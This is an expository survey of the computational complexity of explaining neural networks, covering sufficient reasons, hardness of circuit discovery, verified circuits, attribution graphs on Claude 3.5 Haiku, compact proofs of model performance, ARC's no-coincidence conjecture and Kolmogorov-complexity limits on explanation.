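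Finding the smallest sufficient reason for an ordinary network's decision may require an exponential number of calls to the verifier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, avoid this by using models that add up the outputs of one small neural network per feature. For each feature, a verifier estimates how far small changes could push the total towards the opposite decision. They sort the features by these estimates, as one sorts the weights of a single unit, and then use binary search to find the smallest number of features that suffices. With 30 features, this search takes about five calls to the verifier.

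On a breast cancer data set, the new method found explanations with an average of 4 features in 36 seconds. The standard method, which removes features in a fixed order, took 635 seconds and kept an average of 16.6. On FICO HELOC, a data set about home loans, the new method took 318 seconds and the standard method 146, but the new method's explanations averaged 5.6 features instead of 15.6, so a loan applicant could more easily keep them in mind.

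The researchers also tried replacing each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took about seven seconds on the home-loan data, but the verifier confirmed only 25% of the resulting explanations. Samples can miss a narrow dip in a function, and such a dip can lower the total enough to change the decision.

Under the classification in *Additive Models Explained*, finding these smallest sufficient reasons is intractable in the worst case because the features can take a continuous range of values. It was feasible here because each small network has only one input, and a verifier can order the features without finding each network's exact minimum. The researchers say that verifiers do not yet work on state-of-the-art models, so explanations with such guarantees are still limited to much smaller networks.

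## How hard is it to find the parts of a network that produce a behaviour?

A sufficient reason identifies the facts about a loan applicant that settled a decision, but an engineer who wants to repair the bank's model needs to know which parts of the model were responsible. In circuit discovery, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components that produces the behaviour under study by itself. The components can be single neurons, groups of neurons or the connections between them. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes finding a circuit from the later step of describing what each component does in terms people understand.

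The first task alone involves too many candidates to test one by one. Most language models are transformers, which contain attention heads that move information between the words of a text. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads and therefore 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

A search can be easy even with that many sets to choose from. A single unit with 144 features has just as many sets of features, but sorting the features by importance quickly finds its smallest sufficient reason. To prove that the search is hard, one has to show that no comparable shortcut works for every network.

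### Six parts where one would do

It is also unclear what makes a circuit small enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. The network has six parts and outputs 1 if an odd number of those parts output 1. The parts behave as follows.

| Part | Output |
|---|---|
| A | y |
| B and C | x |
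| D and E | 1 if x and y differ, otherwise 0 |
| F | always 0 |

B and C cancel each other out, as do D and E, so the network always outputs y. If a missing part counts as 0, 16 of the 64 subsets also output y for every input. These subsets can be minimal in four senses.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular part breaks it | all six parts |
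| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | removing any one or more parts breaks it | B, D |
| Smallest | no other circuit has fewer parts | A |

Many circuit-discovery methods remove one part at a time and put it back if the behaviour changes too much. In the toy network, such a method can remove F, but removing any other part changes the output. It therefore ends with five parts, whatever order it tries the parts in, although A alone would be enough.

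### Seven requests and their complexity

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define finding circuits in multilayer networks as a set of computational problems. A local circuit has to match the network on a given input, and a global one on every possible input. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the network's output when all the other neurons are removed. They call it minimal if no smaller set of its neurons is also sufficient.

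A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so removing it disables them all. In the toy network, the smallest necessary circuit has three parts, for example A, B and C, because B and D can produce the behaviour without A.

Other searches keep the rest of the network in place. In ablation, a researcher looks for a few neurons whose removal changes the output. In patching, she records the network's activity on one input and copies some of those values into the network while it processes other inputs. She looks for the smallest set of neurons whose copied values make the network answer as it did on the first input.

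| Query | On given inputs | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there one that is also minimal? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce the target output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a necessary circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
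| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits with at most u neurons are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The first row shows why the choice of inputs matters. One can check a proposed local circuit by running it once and comparing its output with the network's. Checking a global circuit requires confirming that it agrees with the network on every input, which is itself a coNP question. The search for a global circuit therefore resembles the question about the lamp with red and blue switches.

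Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard it is to count good circuits, because a simple search would probably succeed if there were many of them. In the toy network, a randomly chosen subset is sufficient about a quarter of the time. But nobody can rely on this for other networks, because counting sufficient circuits is at least as hard as finding one.

### From a party to a circuit

Adolfi and colleagues use a reduction from the clique problem to prove that finding small sufficient circuits is hard. One example of the clique problem is deciding whether any three guests at a party all know each other. In a simple version of the reduction, the network has one input neuron, one neuron for each guest, one for each pair of guests who know each other, and one output neuron. The guest neurons copy the input. Each pair neuron is an "and" gate on the neurons of its two guests, and the output is 1 if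 at least three pair neurons give 1.

Suppose the guests are Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan, and all of them know each other except Ann and Dan. The network has 11 neurons and outputs 1 when the input is 1. A circuit with the same output needs three pair neurons and the neurons of everyone in those pairs. Ann, Ben and Cat all know each other, so their three pairs involve only three people. The circuit built from these pairs has eight neurons, including the input and output neurons.

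If no three guests all knew each other, any three pairs of acquaintances would include at least four people, and the smallest circuit would have at least nine neurons. So as long as at least three pairs of guests know each other, a circuit of eight neurons exists exactly when the host can find three guests who all know each other. The same circuit gives the correct output when the input is 0, so the argument also covers global circuits.

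For a group of k guests, the circuit has k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits in every network would therefore solve the clique problem quickly.

### Shallow networks and near misses

The search remains hard in shallow networks and for small circuits. The party network has only four layers however many guests there are, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. Adolfi and colleagues therefore prove that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even when the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its weights and the circuit itself are all small. They do not limit both depth and width, because that would limit the size of the whole network and make the problem trivially easy.

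A network of 10,000 neurons contains about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of ten neurons. An algorithm need not try them all, but W[1]-hardness is strong evidence that the search is not fixed-parameter tractable. Patching is W[2]-hard, which theorists regard as even harder.

A researcher might accept a circuit that is slightly too large. Suppose an algorithm always found a circuit with at most five more neurons than the smallest one. Someone could join six copies of a network so that any circuit for the whole must include a circuit for each copy. With at most five surplus neurons, at least one copy would have none, and its circuit would be the smallest for the original network. Adolfi and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that no efficient algorithm can stay within any fixed number of neurons of the smallest size.

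These results also rule out an efficient algorithm that can find circuits within any chosen percentage, however small, of the smallest possible size. They don't rule out an efficient algorithm whose circuits are always at most, say, twice as large as necessary. Under further assumptions that theorists widely believe, they also rule out efficient algorithms that are wrong on only a few inputs, and efficient algorithms that are right with high probability on every input.

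### What is easy to find

Finding a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit for a given input takes only polynomial time. The method puts the neurons in a list. The full network reproduces the output and an empty one does not, so removing at least one neuron in the list must break the behaviour once all the earlier ones have been removed. Binary search finds such a neuron, called the breaking point, in about log₂ n tests, or 14 for a network of 10,000 neurons. The resulting circuit reproduces the output, but would stop doing so if the breaking point were removed.

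This gives an engineer somewhere to intervene, but she may learn little else, as the toy network shows. If the list runs from F back to A, the method removes F, E and D without breaking the behaviour, then breaks it by also removing C. It returns A, B and C, with C as the breaking point, although C only cancels out B. If the list runs from A to F, the method returns the whole network, with A as the breaking point.

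Adolfi and colleagues find a similar method for patching. They also show that it is easy to find neurons that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another, such as pictures with and without a particular face, by running the network on all the examples and reading off the values. They suggest it is probably no coincidence that the search for such neurons began early and has stayed popular.

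Some hard queries are manageable in special cases. To test whether an output stays the same whichever neurons are removed from a group of 20, a program can try all 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, however large the rest of the network is. Researchers can also translate the NP-complete queries into satisfiability, the problem of whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Programs for solving satisfiability often work well in practice. Queries about global sufficient circuits probably can't be translated this way efficiently.

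### Does full access to a network help?

Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, but anyone with a trained network can read every weight and switch off any neuron. Adolfi and colleagues quote researchers who expect this access to make mechanisms much easier to discover, and others who hope to extract theories of language or cognition that networks have already learned.

Their proofs count against the first expectation because the problems are NP-hard even when the input is the complete network, with all its connections and weights. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that being able to observe and change everything in a network does not directly make it easy to query or control. They add that, if the results hold more generally, theories inside networks could be as hard to discover as theories of the world outside.

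Comparing networks with the outside world is more speculative. A neuroscientist also has to search through subsets of neurons, but she struggles to measure them and cannot remove one and put it back a moment later. With an artificial network, a researcher can check in one run whether a proposed set of neurons reproduces a given output. Full access therefore solves the measurement problem, which is a large part of the work in neuroscience, but does not shrink the search.

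### Circuits with a proof

A circuit that matches the network on a few images may not match it on slightly different ones. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to rule this out. They run the network and a candidate circuit side by side on the same image, with the circuit's missing components set to zero. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every image within a small distance of the chosen ones. Their method removes components one at a time and puts each one back unless the verifier finds a proof.

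They tested it on four small image networks and compared it with the same procedure run only on sample images. The components were neurons for handwritten digits and filters for the others. A filter is a group of neurons that detect one pattern anywhere in an image. Each circuit covered three images, and the sizes and times are averages.

| Images | Components in network | Size of circuit from samples | Sample circuits that were robust | Size of circuit with proof | Time with proof |
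|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The sample-based searches took less than half a second each, but most of the resulting circuits failed on some input close to the images they had worked on. The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger.

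A second guarantee concerns the components left out of the circuit. Setting them to zero is arbitrary, since some may never be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also looked for circuits that work on the chosen images for all values the omitted components could take on images in a given region. Finding each circuit took between 3 and 90 minutes. On the small photographs, these circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, which hardly narrows down where the behaviour comes from. Circuits without the guarantee were about as large in that experiment, so the demand for a proof does not explain their size.

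Guarantees of this kind can also improve the search. In the toy network, A works alone but A and B together do not. Because adding a part can break a circuit, removing one part at a time gets stuck. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit has to work for every input in a region and for all values that the missing parts could take, even if those values come from different inputs. A larger circuit then only has to work under variation for which the smaller one already worked, so a single pass of removals ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

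The stricter requirement also changes which circuits qualify. If B could output 1 while C output 0, they would no longer cancel out, and A alone would give the wrong answer. A circuit for the toy network would then need every part from A to E. The method reliably finds a subset-minimal circuit, but the one-part circuit is no longer its target.

To find out how close a circuit is to the smallest possible size, Hadad and colleagues collect small sets of components that break the network when removed together. Every valid circuit must include at least one component from each set, so the fewest components that can cover all the sets is a lower bound on circuit size. Finding that number is another NP-complete covering problem, but existing programs can often solve it. On the digit network, some circuits from the one-at-a-time method matched the bound, so they were the smallest possible.

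As with sufficient reasons, verifiers limit the method to small networks. Its guarantees for a circuit also assume that someone has already chosen the images. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a different problem, that a method may find another circuit when the examples of the behaviour change. It cites an experiment in which circuits in transformers changed markedly when researchers only paraphrased the prompts.

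### Tracing a language model's answers

Researchers at Anthropic did without such proofs to study a model that people use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model released in October 2024, answered particular prompts.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of neurons would explain little. The researchers therefore trained a more readable replacement for the model's neurons. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. For each prompt, they did the following:

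1. They ran the replacement and added error nodes to make up for the differences between its activity and the original's. They copied the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them.
2. They drew a graph of how the active features affected each other and the answer, and removed those with little influence.
3. They grouped related features by hand and labelled the groups.
4. They changed the features' activity in the original model to test whether the graph had predicted the effects.

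When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct path operated alongside these two steps. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento".

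Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied a first line ending in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and suppressing them changed how likely the line was to end with "rabbit". The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement may have lacked the right features.

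Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successful cases cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that their examples are a biased sample because the tools work better on some prompts than on others. Some of the tests are weaker than they look, because the technique guarantees certain effects on features in the early layers. The researchers consider changes in the model's final answer the best evidence, and the Sacramento experiment produced such a change.

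That experiment resembles a patching query, since it uses activity from one prompt to change the answer to another. But the researchers chose their change by labelling features and comparing two prompts, rather than by searching for the smallest change that would work. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes this slow manual analysis as a bottleneck and tries to automate the grouping of features, with tests on two circuits for capitals.

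### What do the theorems forbid?

The hardness results rule out a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every network. Nobody claims that the practical methods do this. Adolfi and colleagues point out that one popular method, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, runs in polynomial time and is therefore unlikely to find minimal circuits in general. They think it often produces interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why the circuits it finds can fail on new inputs, include unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

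Computational hardness only partly explains these failures. A method that tests a circuit on 100 prompts could miss a failure on the next one even if checking every prompt were easy. The theorems explain why researchers cannot simply check them all. Circuits can also differ because a network has several equally good ones. In the toy network, B with D, B with E, C with D and C with E are all subset-minimal, and unlimited computing power would give no reason to prefer one.

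Practical methods can also change the problem. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* gives every connection a number instead of deciding whether it is in or out, which partly avoids the search through subsets. *MechRL* (2026) trains a program to remove connections from a model, rewarding it when the remaining circuit still reproduces the behaviour. The trained program found circuits for the twelve behaviours it was trained on and for others it had not seen, without a new search for each. It can use patterns that these behaviours share, so its success does not refute the hardness results. A method that refuted them would also have to work on networks built from guest lists.

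A heuristic can find the smallest circuit, as some results on the digit network show. Hadad and colleagues could confirm this because the network had only 31 components and a verifier could supply the lower bound. Researchers have no comparable bound for a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they could not tell if a circuit they found there was far larger than necessary.

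## Can the length of a proof or a description measure how well a network is understood?

Researchers who have found a circuit still need a way to tell how much of the network it explains. One proposal is to use the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. Anyone can prove this without understanding the network, by running it on every possible input. Someone who knows how it works should be able to skip most of those runs, so a shorter proof might indicate more understanding.

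### Picking the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 16,777,216 possible inputs. A person checking one per second, eight hours a day, would need 583 days. Gross and colleagues estimate that running a network on all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 39 hours at a billion per second. Doing so is a brute-force proof of the network's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the 151 networks.

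The networks all work in much the same way. Each has a single attention head, which gives every number in the input a weight. The weight for 52 is about 3.4 times the weight for 51, and the weight grows by the same factor with each further step up. The head copies the numbers into the output scores in proportion to their weights, so the largest number usually gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000.

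Someone who knows this can reason about inputs she has not tried. With 17, 52, 9 and 30, almost all the weight goes to 52. With 51, 51, 51 and 52, the largest number gets only about 53% of the weight, so she would look for mistakes among inputs like these.

The explanation also makes a shorter proof possible. Because the head takes a weighted average, the researchers could prove that a network handles a mixed input correctly if it handles certain simpler ones correctly. For 17, 52, 9, 30, the simpler inputs have 52 as their largest number, end in 30, and include at most one of the other two numbers, as in 17, 52, 17, 30. The researchers therefore need to check only combinations of three numbers, and there are at most 64³, or 262,144, of these. This takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, but guarantees an average accuracy of only 95.3%, because they must count an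 input as a mistake whenever they cannot confirm the answer this way.

They devised 102 proof strategies in all, most of which check only pairs of numbers. The last column below gives their estimate of how many values someone would still have to look up after accepting the explanation. For brute force, this is 64 output scores for every input, or about a billion values.

| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
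|---|---|---|---|
| every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| pairs, without a trick for bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| pairs, with a crude approximation of one part | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

The trick for bounding sums, which accounts for half of the 70.2%, is to combine the terms that depend on the same quantity before looking for the worst case. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but working out the worst case for each part separately gives 0 and −10, which proves only that the total is at least −10.

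Gross and colleagues knew where to use this trick because they had found which parts of the network hardly vary. But the trick is general mathematics, so a better bound may partly reflect a cleverer proof rather than a better understanding of the network. The measure also has two dimensions, the number of operations and the guarantee, so it doesn't always show which of two proofs is better. For example, a proof with 2²¹ operations and a guarantee of 70% is not clearly better or worse than one with 2²⁵ operations and a guarantee of 95%.

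### Why short proofs give weak guarantees

To shorten their proofs, Gross and colleagues replaced parts of the network with simpler versions. A full table of attention has 4,096 entries, one for each possible pair of a last number and another number in the input. Attention hardly depends on the last number, so a single list of 64 weights is a good approximation. Because the approximation is not exact, the proof has to allow for the worst error that the omitted details could cause. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually tighter for networks that fitted the approximation better. A weak guarantee can therefore be a sign that the explanation has left something out.

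Errors also build up. The attention table is the product of several smaller tables, each of which has a good approximation too. But when the researchers approximated them separately, they did not know how the small errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst case. The assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. For example, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 100.

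Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a major obstacle. They suspect there is often no short explanation, in terms people understand, for why the errors mostly cancel out. If so, someone could know everything worth knowing about how a network works and still have no short proof that it performs well.

The savings are much greater for longer inputs. With 20 numbers instead of four, there are about 10³⁶ inputs, and brute force would take around 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The proof that checks combinations of three numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed accuracy of at least 88.4%. But these are one-layer networks doing a very simple task, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

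### Rival explanations and larger models

Proof length is more informative when researchers compare explanations of the same network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) makes this comparison for networks that combine symmetries, such as the ways of rearranging four objects. Its explanation led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations had. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out, the method tests for accuracy and simplicity together. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Earlier work on networks that do clock arithmetic described one part of the network by listing what it does for every input, an approach that *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises. The list is accurate, but it is no shorter than the part it describes and offers little insight.

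In all this work, researchers had to write the proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in many layers of a model using one shared list of features. The proof then follows the description's error through the model. If the error is at most ε at one layer, the next layer can magnify differences by at most a factor K, and the description adds a new error of at most δ, then the error at the next layer is at most

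Kε + δ

With K = 2 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten. The actual bounds on the full model are too loose to guarantee anything, although the bounds on some single layers are not.

Some of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, and the neuron's response to them together differs from the sum of its responses to each. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, with the aim of avoiding such interactions. In one layer, they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron. This preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The strongest feature can differ between neurons and between words, so the 63% does not mean that a handful of features explains the layer.

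### Must an outrageous coincidence have a reason?

One might first ask whether a short explanation has to exist. Nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but mathematicians would be astonished if 3 made up 11% of the digits. The mathematician Timothy Gowers attributes this to a belief that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, applies the same idea to trained networks. A network with random weights almost never performs a task well, so there should be a reason why a trained one does.

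Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) turns this belief into a precise conjecture about logic circuits, like the wiring of the lamp, and not the circuits that researchers look for inside neural networks. The logic circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and they are reversible, meaning that every output comes from exactly one input. The conjecture is about a property P, which a circuit has if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

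With n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output with the same ending, so about 1,024 of them would. The chance that none would is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has P, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm, the verifier, that reads a circuit together with an extra string of bits, called the advice. It meets two conditions:

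- for every circuit with P, there is some advice of polynomial length that makes the verifier accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, and the verifier checks it. For the circuit that flips every bit, the advice might be that each final bit passes through one "not" gate and nothing else.

An explanation of this kind need not be a proof. A circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any pattern has P by chance about 37% of the time. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has P, but the only structure it can use is the untouched bits, which the circuits without P also have. It will therefore accept some circuits that lack P.

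If the verifier could never make such mistakes, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. For any lamp with n switches, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits unchanged when the lamp is on and flips them when it is off. This circuit has P exactly when no setting of the switches turns the lamp on. With a perfect verifier, there would therefore be a short, quickly checked proof for every lamp that can never light, and few theorists believe such proofs always exist.

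Neyman first considered a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 for every input. But a verifier could test that on a few random inputs and ignore the advice. Sampling is of little use for P, because with n = 100 only about one relevant input in 10³⁰ would show that a circuit lacks P.

### What the conjecture would settle

If the conjecture is true, every circuit with P has an explanation that is short relative to the circuit and quick to check. Neyman expects its length to be roughly proportional to the circuit's size, but he warns that the advice might work without describing the circuit's structure in any natural way. The explanation could also be hard to find. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) notes that most cryptographers think any program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs.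 A scrambled network could have a short explanation that nobody could find in the finished weights, so the Center hopes to record the structure as it develops during training.

If the conjecture is false, some circuits have P with no short, checkable reason that distinguishes them from ordinary circuits. Neyman says the conjecture's failure might make the Center lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense, unless it failed because of a flaw in how he stated it.

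Disproving the conjecture would be a major result in complexity theory. If NP equals coNP, a perfect verifier exists, and the conjecture is true provided that random circuits hardly ever have property P. Under that condition, a disproof would therefore also prove that NP and coNP differ, and so that the classes P and NP differ. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

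The principle does not require a reason for every unlikely fact. Jacob Hilton, also of the Center, points out that people can state many possible coincidences. Ten bits can pick out any one of 1,024 statements, and if each statement has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck.

### Estimates instead of proofs

In response to compact proofs, the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes explanations that make a network's behaviour expected without guaranteeing it. An explanation's score is its length in bits plus the surprise that remains for someone who accepts it. The worked example is a small logic circuit that outputs "true" for all 256 inputs. Treating each output as a coin flip leaves 256 bits of surprise, while the best explanation in the example has a total score of 23 bits. However, the score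 depends on which circuits one regards as typical, and the Center has no principled way to choose them.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating how often a network behaves in a given way, with at least the accuracy that random testing would achieve in the same time. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the three estimates. By 2026 the Center had a method that beats sampling at estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights, but it had not yet fully understood any non-trivial case of turning a network's learned structure into advice for such estimates.

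These explanations are meant for an algorithm rather than a person to read. The Center expects that they could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

### The shortest program

Gross and colleagues measure proof length as the number of operations. Kolmogorov complexity instead measures the length of a description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f correctly for every input. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant that does not depend on f.

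Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to argue that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about the model's output for at least one input. He treats an explanation as a function g that stands in for the model f, and g is simpler when K(g) is less than K(f). If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would then be no greater than K(g), so g would not be simpler than f.

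The argument guarantees only one error. A network might label images of 100 black or white pixels by whether the number of black pixels is odd, except for one patternless image, which it labels the other way. A program for the network must include that image, which takes about 100 bits. The rule without the exception is much shorter and wrong for one image in 10³⁰. This error hardly matters to someone who wants to know how the network usually works, but it could matter a great deal to an engineer who suspects that somebody planted the exception.

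How much accuracy a shorter description loses depends on the function. Listing a yes-or-no answer for every black-and-white 100-pixel image takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits, and fewer than one in a thousand of the functions that give such answers have a program even ten bits shorter than the list. Trained networks are far from typical, because their weights already describe the function in vastly fewer bits than the list. A million 32-bit weights take up only 32 million bits.

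Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output cannot change too quickly. One can approximate such a function by dividing its inputs into a grid and storing one value per cell. With ten divisions per feature, two features need 100 cells and ten features need ten billion. Rao concludes that explanations become exponentially more complex as the number of features grows. But a grid is only one way to describe a smooth function. For example, a weighted sum of 100 features is smooth, and its 100 weights describe it exactly.

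He finds that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in a limited region. Similarly, a doctor can follow how a huge decision tree labels one patient without understanding the whole tree.

Nobody can use Kolmogorov complexity as a direct measure, because no algorithm can compute it for every function. A researcher who finds a shorter program for a network has shown that K(f) is at most that program's length, but usually cannot tell whether an even shorter one exists.

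### Short descriptions that are hard to understand

Rao suggests that K(g) corresponds to the least mental effort needed to understand g. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, is a good counterexample. The Alignment Research Center points out that a random seed and a short program containing the games' rules and the learning algorithm determine everything about the network. But someone with only these would have to repeat all of the training before predicting a single move. The Center suggests that a better description might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

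The two measures can rank proofs in opposite orders. For the networks that pick the largest number, "run the network on every input" is a very short instruction, but it takes 2⁴⁷ operations to carry out. The proofs that check pairs of numbers are far longer to state but take far less time to run.

Small networks can also be hard to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. All the weights of the largest would fit on a few printed pages. The researchers do not think their field is close to fully understanding these networks.

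Conversely, something can be easy to understand even if the shortest program that produces it is long. A random string of a million bits has no description much shorter than itself, but we know everything important about it once we know it's random. Theorists therefore use another measure, called sophistication, which counts only the bits that describe a string's structure and ignores those that distinguish it from similar strings. A random string has almost no sophistication. Sophistication comes closer to measuring what a person wants from an explanation, but no algorithm can compute it either, unless one limits how long the programs may run.

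A compact proof may still be too long for a person to survey. Even the proofs that check pairs involve about two million operations, which would take 73 working days at one per second. A person can grasp the argument that these checks are enough and leave the checks themselves to a computer, as Appel and Haken did. One could test whether she also understands the network by asking her why it might get an input such as 51, 51, 51, 52 wrong.

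## Do hardness results show that a system cannot be understood?

Engineers thoroughly understand circuits that multiply two whole numbers. They can explain every gate, and a child who knows long multiplication can follow the method. Yet nobody knows a fast way to find two numbers, both larger than 1, that make such a circuit output a given number. This is the factoring problem, and Aaronson points out that most cryptography on the internet depends on its being hard.

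An explanatory query can therefore be intractable, as far as anyone knows, even though people understand the system perfectly well. Understanding a system seems to require answers to only some questions about it. One could object that a person who cannot find the inputs lacks one of the abilities that Hills requires, giving the right explanation for a slightly different outcome, but that standard would imply that no mathematician understands multiplication.

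### Are trained networks among the hard cases?

Standard hardness results are about the worst case. Theorists build the networks in their proofs to encode problems about guest lists or logic gates, and the networks that training produces may be much easier to explain. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) supports this with a comparison to biology. Living things evolve under constraints, so the same motifs recur and biologists can learn to recognise them. Training also works under constraints, such as a fixed number of parameters, so trained networks may have recurring motifs too. The paper expresses the belief that people can fully reverse-engineer neural networks, with about as much effort as it takes to interpret biological ones.

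They present this as a belief, not a result, and the comparison with biology can also count against it, since biologists are still a long way from explaining how a brain works. There is some direct evidence that training produces orderly networks. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers, and all of them work in much the same way. However, those networks have only one layer and perform a very simple task.

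Nobody has proved that training avoids the hard cases. The constraints don't guarantee it, because finding a small circuit remains hard even in shallow networks with small weights. Training could also put a hard problem into a network. If engineers successfully trained a network to multiply large numbers, finding the inputs that give a certain output would mean factoring that output. Hard cases would not be rare, since cryptographers produce them by picking large primes at random.

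How much the worst case matters also depends on where a network came from. A researcher studying an ordinary image classifier can reasonably hope that it is not one of the networks that are hardest to analyse, but an auditor who suspects that somebody has hidden a fault in a network cannot, because that person may have made it hard to analyse on purpose.

### One network of a fixed size

Hardness theorems describe how the work grows as models get larger, but a bank has one model of a fixed size. Suppose someone proposes a sufficient reason for a refusal that leaves 20 yes-or-no features free. If the model can process a thousand applications per second, a program can check all 1,048,576 completions in less than 18 minutes. With 50 free features, the same check would take about 36,000 years. The theorem is the same in both cases, so researchers have to measure running times to find out which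 queries are feasible for a real network. Bassan and colleagues found that a provable explanation took minutes for a handwritten digit and hours for a traffic sign.

Tractability also doesn't show that a person can cope with a problem. Adding up weights takes a number of steps proportional to how many there are, which theorists regard as very fast, but a person adding one weight per second would need nearly 140,000 working years to add up a trillion.

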